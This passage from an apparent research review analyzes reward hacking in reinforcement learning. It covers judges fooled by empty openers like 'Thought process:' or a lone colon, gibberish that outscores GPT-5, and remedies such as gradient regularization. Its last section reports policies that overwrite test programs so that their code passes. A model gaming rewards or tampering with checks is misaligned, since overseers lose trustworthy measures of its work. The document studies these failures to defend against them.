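Later training runs also ended in mistakes that the evaluators shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve grade-school math problems using the judgments of several language models instead of an answer key. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

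Sometimes judges share a mistake because it lies in their instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained to satisfy written criteria for medical answers. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained policy to its base on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the criteria. Judges of the same class preferred the base policy on 78.4% of prompts when asked for an overall judgment without the criteria. Adding more judges with the same criteria wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

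An exploit that still works against an ensemble of reward models must come from something the models share, such as preference data, pretraining or a rubric. A broad bias is the more likely explanation, because the models learned from the same sort of comparisons but may extrapolate differently to strings unlike any of them. But a single strange string could also fool every model, so an exploit that works across models may still work on only a few prompts.

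### When developers correct one bias

Correcting a bias can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested length bias with three answers to each math problem: a concise correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one padded to nearly 480 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored at chance when the correct answer was concise but did well when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer.

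Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the response with an added bias always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, where the models had been no more biased than people before retraining.

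A correction can also look successful because of how researchers measure it. One published method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each choosing among 64 responses per prompt. With all prompts pooled, the average correlation between score and length fell in magnitude from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now favored shorter answers. The correlation within each prompt is the relevant measure, because best-of-n and policy-gradient training both compare responses to the same prompt.

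Fein and colleagues had more success by changing the reward model's internal activity. They found the direction that separates padded from concise correct answers and removed it before the final score. This reduced the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04, and the chosen responses won more comparisons for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, they won 46%. The method also reduced the penalty on hedging, but it could not remove agreement with users' mistakes without losing justified agreement.

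In the main experiment of Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty seemed to create a new problem. They repeated their GRPO runs with the reward reduced by λ points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each value of λ:

| λ | Tokens per response | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
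| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, in which training that can no longer gain from length exploits confidence instead. The accuracy results support a more cautious reading. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy, and the accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is imprecise (95% interval 29% to 52%). They did not test directly whether the reward model scored the new policy's answers higher for sounding confident. It is also unclear whether there was much length bias to correct, since training without a penalty lengthened answers only from 192 to 204 tokens, although a 256-token limit left them little room to grow.

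Their mathematical example gives a clearer reason to expect side effects. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ under the base policy, and the reward model gives a bonus of a points per unit of the first. Removing that bonus changes the average of the second feature under the KL-optimal policy by

−ρ · a / β

Hedging adds words, so confidence and length may be negatively correlated. With a correlation of ρ = −0.3, a = 0.5 and β = 1, removing the length bonus would raise confidence by 0.15 standard deviations. If the features were uncorrelated, confidence would stay the same, and if they were positively correlated, it would fall. Lamparth and colleagues' phrase "redirected pressure" is therefore a little misleading, because there is no fixed amount of exploitation that must move to another feature when one bonus is removed.

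The side effects of a length penalty can therefore differ between settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite other researchers' PPO run with a length penalty, which ended in over-cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. In their own GRPO runs, a length penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to pushback, although one might expect it to increase agreement because they found that chatbot responses endorsing a user's bad behavior were about 125 characters shorter than others.

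No one knows how common substitution is. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included the measurements needed to rule it out. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule it out, even with access to the true reward, because whether substitution happens also depends on what the policy writes after training. To check for it, a developer has to train or select with the corrected reward model and then measure several other features.

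### Biases that researchers plant

When researchers plant a bias themselves, they know what the reward model favors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a larger Qwen model. A second judge added 0.5 points whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed format. They tested each bonus separately on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for eight combinations.

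The policy exploited the bonus in six of them, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Every bonus was the same size, so the size of the error can't explain this variation. The policy found a bonus sooner when responses with the feature also tended to be good ones. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, using an odds ratio that is above 1 if the feature is more common among successful responses.

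The bonus for particular words best illustrates the covariance rule. Exploitation began at step 116 on instruction-following tasks, where the bonus had an odds ratio of 1.09, and at step 460 on health questions, where the ratio was 0.57. Within each type of task, the order of the three odds ratios also matched the order of the starting times, as the rule predicts, though there were only six runs.

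Frequency probably matters too, because under the same rule a bonus has little effect on a rare feature. Exploitation never began in the other two combinations, blessings in instruction-following tasks and the fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote such responses too rarely and might have needed many more training steps. The format was also difficult for this small model, which produced it only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

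Training on health questions without a planted bonus raised the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Experiments built around a known bias cannot count unknown outliers. Researchers choose a feature and build a detector for it, so they notice other exploits only by accident. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the proxy reward differs from the clean reward only by the planted bonus, by definition, so a string that fooled the clean judge would be scored as good work.

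Similar limits apply when researchers plant the behavior itself. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies to produce known exploits about 4% of the time before the main training run, so that a judge that accepted one attempt in ten would reward roughly one such response per step. This guarantees that training has something to reinforce, but it doesn't show how many other strings would fool the same judge or how often an ordinary policy would write one.

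## Extreme outliers in reward models: direct searches and the sharpness of reward

To find errors that nobody planted, researchers can search a reward model directly for text that it overrates. Such searches have found gibberish that leading reward models score tens of points above good answers. That gap is much smaller than the theorems about heavy tails require, and an ordinary model would almost never write such text. However, the most successful searches used policy gradients, so ordinary training methods can find some of these errors.

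### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have the heavy tails that their theorems require. They used Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2 7B-chat had written, which are closer to what a base policy produces.

They plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, which settles at a steady value if the tail follows a power law. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, with one outlier. The Hill estimate was about 0.2 for the highest scores, which is consistent with a tail of t⁻⁵, but it fluctuated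 elsewhere.

A sample of this size reveals little about the far tail. If a type of extreme response never appears among 16,000 texts, its probability could still be as high as one in 5,000. The most efficient exploits in the earlier power-law example had probabilities of 10⁻¹² or less.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings, using the reward model's gradient to choose which tokens to replace. The best string they found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama gave this string a log-probability of about −1,340, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². That works out to about one in 24,000 per token, close to the one in 32,000 expected from picking tokens at random from Llama's vocabulary.

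Suppose a policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and writes this string the other 1%. Its KL divergence from Llama is about

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,340) = 13.35 nats

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The average reward rises by only 0.01 · (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. For the same KL divergence, a policy could write only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses. If the scores are normally distributed, this would raise the average reward by almost five standard deviations.

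Even the KL-optimal policy would almost never produce this string at ordinary values of β. With a lead of 2.57 points, the string could get a substantial share of the probability only if β were below about 0.002.

These results come from two small reward models from around 2023. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, and that OpenAI's private models might have had heavier tails.

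### Scoring every one-word answer

For very short answers, a search can cover every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

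In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. The smallest Gemma model's top token was about seven standard deviations above the average, whereas the highest of 256,000 draws from a normal distribution would typically be about 4.5 above.

The top token was "LOVE", and "wonder", "hope" and "bliss" also ranked near the top. A few tokens in the vocabulary are good answers to this question and nearly all the rest are bad, so even a perfect reward model would produce a long upper tail. The tail in the reward is therefore weak evidence that the model makes rare, extreme errors.

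The errors that Christian and colleagues did find were mostly systematic. Most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones. Some did so even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, and the researchers suspect that the preference comes from pretraining. It would slightly lower the scores of strings of rare tokens. Some models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. On a website where people rank things against each other, "Black people" came 203rd out of about 7,500 entries, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. Such an error can make a policy avoid a subject, but it doesn't attract the policy to anything in particular.

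Longer answers are too numerous to score one by one, so Christian and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search on the small Gemma model. The best single token had scored 4.6. The best three-token answer scored 9.4, and the best answer of about twenty tokens, to a slightly different question, scored 9.7. The long answers were ungrammatical but still recognizably about love, or about there being no single best thing. The lowest-scoring answers were strings of programming fragments. In these few searches, longer answers offered far more combinations to try, but scores showed no sign of growing without limit.

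### Training a model to fool the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found much worse answers by training a language model to look for them. They rewarded it for responses that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. The method needs no access to the target's internals, and it uses RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm that some developers also use for ordinary training.

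In their first experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and labeled the data for two smaller ones. They counted an attack as a success if the target scored the attacking response higher than another response and the true reward scored it lower. A stricter test required the attacking response to score above average on the target and almost two standard deviations below average on the true reward.

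For comparison, they also trained a policy on the target reward alone, for three times as long as gave the best results. On test prompts, the two policies had the following success rates:

| | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the target reward alone | 8% | 1% |
| Policy trained to find bad responses | 100% | 100% |

Both policies faced the same reward model. The one that trained on the target reward often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The reward model's worst errors were available to it too, but it did not find them in 150 steps.

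The attack also had to favor low-quality answers strongly to find them reliably. When Bukharin and colleagues gave both reward models equal weight, the strict success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. Ordinary training is not designed to favor low-quality answers.

They then attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. According to human judges, the attacks succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time, compared with about 20% for ordinary over-optimization. The first model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models, so an ensemble would probably catch many of them.

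A policy can repeat the prompt or leave out punctuation on any question. These errors are large and affect rare responses, but they are also broad, like the overrated stock phrase described earlier. Once a policy had produced one of these responses, training on every other prompt could reinforce the behavior.

Bukharin and colleagues also added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with a better answer. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and ordinary training against the corrected reward model could continue for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. This suggests that ordinary training eventually exploits errors related to those the attack found. But the extra comparisons may have taught the reward model something more general, since responses trained against the corrected version also grew little in length.

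### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The search that used the text least like natural language also produced the highest scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. They trained a language model only on the reward model's scores, using GRPO with no KL penalty. A fixed conversion turned everything the language model wrote into meaningless text before the reward model scored it.

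| Response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Converted text before training | −18.2 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 |
| Converted text after training | 43.8 |

After training, all 800 test responses consisted of repeated code fragments and scraps of several languages, yet each outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Another reward model, built on Qwen, also gave higher scores to gibberish produced by training than to GPT-5's answers more than 90% of the time.

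This reward model does have outliers of the kind the theorems describe, in that it scores worthless text far above good text. But a lead of 26 points is far smaller than the thousands or millions in the power-law example, and the design of such networks limits how high a score can go. For instance, Llama-based reward models rescale their internal activations to a standard size just before computing the score.

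The KL penalty would also usually outweigh a lead of this size. At β = 0.1, a 26-point lead offsets about 263 nats of improbability. If each of the 2,048 tokens in a response were as improbable as those in the string Kwa and colleagues found, the total would be over 20,000 nats. Repetitive text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so the real total could be much lower. Even so, the KL-optimal policy would favor the gibberish over answers as good as GPT-5's only if the base policy gave its tokens an average probability of at least about 88%.

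These errors look less isolated than the nonsense string about kettles, for two reasons. Before training, the converted text already outscored GPT-5 about 1% of the time, so GRPO had successes to reinforce from the start. The average score then rose from −18 to 44 during training, which a policy gradient could not have achieved if every neighboring string had scored badly.

The high scores can still be fragile. Zhang and colleagues took the responses from another version of the attack, which averaged 33.6, cut them short and scored them again. The responses averaged about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's answers, and rose above 30 only at the full 2,048 tokens.

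The conversion gave the policy a starting point outside natural language. An ordinary policy starts from fluent answers, and to reach this gibberish it would have to pass through a lot of broken text, most of which scores badly. Ordinary training avoids the gibberish mainly because of where it starts, since the algorithm can exploit gibberish once a policy writes it.

### Following the reward's own gradient

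Policy-gradient training uses only the reward model's scores for sampled responses. But a reward model is a neural network, so it also has a derivative, which shows how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

Some methods for training image generators use this derivative. A generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z, θ), where θ stands for its parameters, and the chain rule gives

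∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂image) · (∂image/∂θ)

The first factor gives the direction in which to adjust every value in the image to raise the score. This doesn't work directly for text, because a token can't change by a small amount. The searches by Kwa and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues used the derivative only to suggest which tokens to swap.

The derivative can immediately reveal an error that sampling would have great difficulty noticing. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colors has 786,432 values. Suppose changing any one of them by 0.01 moves the score by 0.00001. If training uses the derivative to change every value by that amount in the favorable direction, the score rises by about 7.9. If it changes each value by the same amount in a random direction, the score typically moves by about 0.009.

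The known exploits partly fit this account. Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) differentiates through ImageReward, a reward model that predicts human preferences between images. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL produced overly detailed images with high-frequency noise, the sort of fine pattern that the calculation would predict. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes another method that differentiates through a reward model. Its images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time.

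The errors are easier to see with policy gradients. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator this way on several rewards, and the training exploited broad biases. A reward for human preference led to garish, over-saturated colors, while rewards for showing the requested objects led to simpler scenes with the objects in the center.

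Every reward they tried also led to distorted objects and duplicated limbs. This may not be exploitation in the usual sense. Hong and colleagues tested the human-preference model on 202 pairs of images, one distorted and one not, and it scored the undistorted image higher 53% of the time. A reward model that is nearly insensitive to distortion barely rewards it, but also doesn't stop it from appearing as a side effect of training.

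Hong and colleagues report an earlier hypothesis that methods with access to the reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking. But policy gradients can cause a collapse too, so the difference is not clear. In an experiment in *PRDP* (2024), a generator trained by policy gradient without a KL penalty came to produce similar images for every prompt. The reward model scored only the beauty of the image and did not take the prompt as input, so ignoring the prompt did not lower the reward. These studies also used different generators and rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from the training method.

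In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image greatly raise its score. They measured the sharpness of the reward around generated images, meaning how far the score falls under the worst small change. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using the reward's gradient, greater sharpness went with lower scores from two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Quantities that drift during training often correlate, so this doesn't prove that sharpness causes the decline. Their remedy provides stronger evidence. They trained on the lowest score in a small neighborhood of each image instead of the image's own score, and did the same for small changes to the generator's parameters. Each method reduced reward hacking, and the two worked best together.

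### Why a flat maximum should mean a more accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a similar idea to language models trained with policy gradients. They argue that reward hacking often means settling on a sharp maximum, where a small change in the policy's parameters would greatly reduce the reward, rather than a flat one, where the reward would hardly change.

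Their remedy is to maximize

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from places where the reward changes steeply with the parameters. This is gradient regularization, and unlike a KL penalty it doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the training program calculates the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it and calculates the gradient again.

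In theory, this should help because the penalty favors flat maxima. At a flat maximum, small changes to the parameters produce slightly different responses with almost the same reward, so the reward must also be fairly flat across similar responses. If similar responses really are of similar quality, a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

Ackermann and colleagues put a number on the last step. Call a pair of responses sharp if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that K is larger than Lδ. The reward model's loss on comparisons between the policy's own responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

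2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · (probability of drawing a sharp pair)

For example, if K is 3, Lδ is 0.5, and one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022. By comparison, a reward model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a total loss of 0.69.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy draws them from a normal distribution of fixed shape, and that the proxy reward itself is smooth. Text has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

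The inequality shows that sharp pairs imply an inaccurate reward, but not that a reward without them is accurate. A length bias of 0.1 points per sentence never produces a sharp pair, because adding one sentence barely changes the score. Ackermann and colleagues say their method could even favor maxima that are flat but wrong. If the theory is right, gradient regularization should prevent training from exploiting steep errors but do little about a gradual length bias.

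### Gradient regularization against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the chat experiments, the reward model was trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1 Nano also compared the final policy's answers with reference answers. In the experiments on grade-school math word problems, the reward came from either a small language model judge or a program that checked the answer.

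| Test | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat win rate, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat win rate, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math accuracy with a judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math accuracy with a judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
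| Math accuracy with a program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math accuracy with a program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization had the best result in every row. The gains were largest when a weak judge supplied the reward, where one would expect the most reward hacking. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The policy learned to exploit the judge even though the judge had access to the correct answer. In the smaller model's run, the exploit was excessive brackets and new HTML tags.

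In the last two rows, gradient regularization still helped by three or four points even though a program checked the answers, which left no learned errors to exploit. This suggests that better reward accuracy is only part of the explanation. Ackermann and colleagues think gradient regularization kept the models from concentrating on the easier points for correct formatting. It may also make training more stable. The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain in mathematics than in chat, because they did not tune the strength of either penalty for mathematics.

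A separate experiment shows how much the path of training can matter. Ackermann and colleagues kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the base policy in it with the current policy. If each stage reached its KL-optimal policy, every reset would multiply the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). After i stages the result would be

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(i · r(x, y) / β)

which is exactly the policy that a single stage with the weaker penalty β/i would aim for. In practice, the two methods gave different results. On a summarization task, a Pythia model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty, even though Ackermann and colleagues had tried a range of values for β. Lowering β gradually during training helped but did not close the gap. The ideal policy was the same, so something about the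 route must have made the difference.

### Does ordinary training drift into sharp regions?

In the run where the policy learned to fool the judge with brackets and tags, the gradient grew as the hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues see this as a sign that the policy was moving into a sharp region. If so, ordinary training exploits errors in sharp regions as well as smooth biases.

The rising gradient is ambiguous evidence, though, because almost any new behavior would produce it. Suppose an exploit has its own logit, the policy uses it with probability P, and it earns D extra points. The gradient for that logit is then P · (1 − P) · D. This is about 0.01 · D when the policy uses the exploit 1% of the time, and 0.25 · D when it uses it half the time. The gradient therefore grows about 25-fold as the exploit spreads, whether the reward around it is sharp or flat.

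Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness more directly in the summarization runs with resets, by changing the policy's parameters slightly in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in reward. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell together. This supports the link between sharpness and inaccurate rewards, but it also shows that the policy moved toward flatter regions later in each stage instead of drifting steadily into sharp ones.

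The comparison between runs is better evidence. Gradient regularization should have little effect on gentle biases such as a length bonus, yet it prevented the collapse in the judge experiments, which is hard to explain if the policies were exploiting only biases of that kind. The exploit that Ackermann and colleagues saw also looks more like a distinct trick than like more of an ordinary feature such as length.

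The trick was still easy for the policy to find. The policy was prompted to put its reasoning and answer inside tags, and part of its reward depended on doing so, so adding extra tags was a small change from what it already wrote. The same trick could also work on any question, unlike a string that fools the reward model only on questions about one narrow topic.

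## Training runs that found a narrow exploit

In some training runs, the policy came to answer almost every prompt with the same few worthless strings. A bias toward long or flattering answers can't explain this. These runs are the strongest evidence against the view that gradient training exploits only broad biases. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the policies were to write such strings before training.

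### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report the clearest case. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers. A model ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acted as the judge. It read the question, the response and the reference answer and replied yes or no, and a yes earned a reward of 1. They used REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01).

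During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose steeply. Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions. Of its responses, 94% consisted only of "Thought Process:" and another 3% only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen such openers made up more than 99% of its output. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

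Zhao and colleagues went on to test the same judge with fixed strings on five collections of questions. None of the strings answers anything, so a reliable judge would reject them all. The table gives the percentage that this judge accepted:

| Response | Factual and commonsense | Open-domain reasoning | Grade-school math | High-school math | Olympiad math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 67% | 68% | 91% | 88% | 82% |
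| a single colon | 49% | 67% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| a blank space | 50% | 57% | 89% | 70% | 18% |
| the Japanese word for "solution" | 25% | 35% | 77% | 55% | 13% |

Other judges made the same mistake at different rates. On average across ten strings and all five collections, LLaMA3-70B accepted 81%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family as the one in the training run accepted only 13%, so a larger judge is not always safer.

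The judge had instructions to say no to anything unclear or incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from its prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, it stopped accepting the strings on grade-school math and accepted only 3% on high-school math. They suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. If so, the wording of an empty response hardly matters, which would explain why so many different empty responses work.

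### Few strings, but nearly every question

The strings are few and look nothing like normal answers, but they earn reward on almost any question, so this exploit is neither a broad bias nor an isolated outlier. Scores are only 0 or 1, so an empty response can never score higher than a correct one, and the theorems about heavy tails don't apply. The closest match among the earlier examples is the stock phrase that a policy seldom writes but the reward model overrates on every prompt.

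Zhao and colleagues don't state how often the untrained model wrote a bare opener, but the rate can be estimated roughly from the size of the run. The policy wrote four responses to each of 30,000 questions, for a total of 120,000. It had to write some bare openers before training could reinforce them, and further updates were needed before they became the usual response. The starting probability was therefore probably well above one in 120,000, unless the policy reached bare openers gradually, through shorter and shorter solutions that the judge also accepted.

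Such a rate is plausible because "Thought process:" is a normal way to begin a solution, and the only odd step is to stop there. Suppose a policy begins 5% of its responses with an opener of this kind and stops right after it in 1% of those. Bare openers would then make up one in 2,000 responses, and the run would sample about 60 of them even if training never made them more common. This exploit needs only one improbable token, the one that ends the response, whereas the nonsense string about kettles needed twenty in a row.

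### Further than the ideal policy would go

In this case, a perfect optimizer would probably have exploited rare errors less than gradient training did, although the theorems about ideal policies suggest that it should exploit them more.

Under the KL-optimal policy, two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the base policy. Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time and writes an acceptable opener once in 2,000 responses, and both earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.01, the KL-optimal policy writes almost nothing that the judge rejects, but only about one in 600 of its responses is an opener, and almost all the rest are correct answers. It would switch to openers only on questions that the base policy hardly ever gets right.

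The collapsed policy also scores lower than the KL-optimal policy on the objective that training was supposed to maximize. Always writing the opener produces a KL divergence of log(2,000), or 7.6 nats, which at this β subtracts 0.076 from the reward and leaves 0.92. The KL-optimal policy gets 0.99 on the same question. The starting probabilities are invented, and Zhao and colleagues normalized the rewards, which changes their scale relative to the penalty. Still, when an exploit's reward never exceeds that of a correct answer, an ideal policy gains little by replacing correct answers it can already produce.

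The policy most likely collapsed because it uses the same parameters for all questions. To earn reward with correct answers, it has to work out a different answer to each question. An opener is the same few tokens every time, so each success makes it more probable on every question. Once openers earn reward 90% of the time, the reward for a correct answer is barely above average, and the gradient toward correct answers almost disappears. Shang and colleagues' policies stagnated on mediocre responses in the same way.

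The choice of opener supports the same conclusion. The judge rewarded the word "Solution" alone about as much as "Thought process:" on all five collections, yet it is not among the thirteen openers that filled the policy's output. The KL-optimal policy would have kept their original odds, but a policy gradient can widen a small initial lead until one string has nearly all the probability.

### Chance, frequency and reliability

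In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers trained ten policies on math problems against a yes-or-no judge, changing only the random seed. Five collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and settled there within about 170 steps. The judge had the same weakness in all ten runs, so the difference came from which outputs each policy happened to sample and training then reinforced.

The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to reject strings it had wrongly accepted, and the collapses stopped. A new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. But if a policy already solves half of its problems, even a string that succeeds 31% of the time has a negative advantage, so training makes it rarer. Zhao and colleagues repaired their judges in a similar way, by adding 20,000 first sentences of solutions, all labeled wrong, to the fine-tuning data. The resulting judges accepted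 almost none of the test strings, but the study did not include training a policy against them.

A more controlled experiment in the same review tests the policy-gradient formula almost directly. Researchers made a checker for arithmetic tasks accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. Accuracy fell more when the trigger's advantage, multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start, was larger. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With the opener "Certainly", accuracy never rose above 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the policy never exploited it.

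An exploit's reliability matters because the policy can also earn reward by doing the task. In Zhao and colleagues' run, an empty response succeeded about nine times in ten, probably more often than the untrained model's real attempts. A policy that was already good at the task would have gained less from exploiting the same weakness.

### Symbols and gibberish

A second judge-based run ended in output that looks more like an outlier. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with GRPO. A program compared each answer with the reference, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected, so that correct answers in an unusual format could still be accepted.

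In one run, the second checker was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the job. Fine-tuning had raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from the reward that GPT-4o, an independent judge, gave to the same policy. Accuracy later collapsed. The policy had learned to write either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text.

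The checker's errors on meaningless text weren't a broad bias, but they weren't isolated either. Huang and colleagues tested the checker with hand-made attacks on 471 problems. It accepted gibberish 11% of the time and bare symbols 30%. A policy that occasionally produced nonsense would therefore have earned a reward for it fairly soon, without having to find one exact string.

The comparison between checkers is less clear. Before fine-tuning, the same model was fooled more often by gibberish (21%) and not much less often by symbols (24%), yet training against it produced no visible reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit it. Chance is at least as plausible, since five of the ten runs described above did not collapse, even though all ten used identical conditions. A third checker, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning,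 was almost never fooled by the attacks, and its rewards during training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

So a search can find a weakness that training does not exploit, and it can also miss one that training does. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a reward model for reasoning steps that withstood gradient-guided attacks, the kind of search Kwa and colleagues ran, but a policy still learned to exploit it during training. Perhaps the policy's own mistakes led it to text that the attackers had not thought to try.

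### Cheating the tests

When a model learns to program, the reward usually comes from running its code against a set of tests. This doesn't require a reward model, but the tests can also have flaws, and in some setups the policy can change them.

*Checking the Checkers* reports on one such setup, in which the policy could overwrite the test program instead of solving the problem. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned this hack, and their true performance stopped improving. In a second version, six models first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained the hack. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of responses.

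Two out of eight and two out of six are similar proportions, and with so few models the difference means nothing. Seeing the hack beforehand may have had more effect on how completely a model switched to it than on whether it switched. Prior exposure wasn't enough by itself, since Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all after the same preparation. The eight models without examples had still seen a great deal of code in pretraining, including test files and programs that edit other files, so they were probably always more likely to overwrite a test than to produce a given random string.

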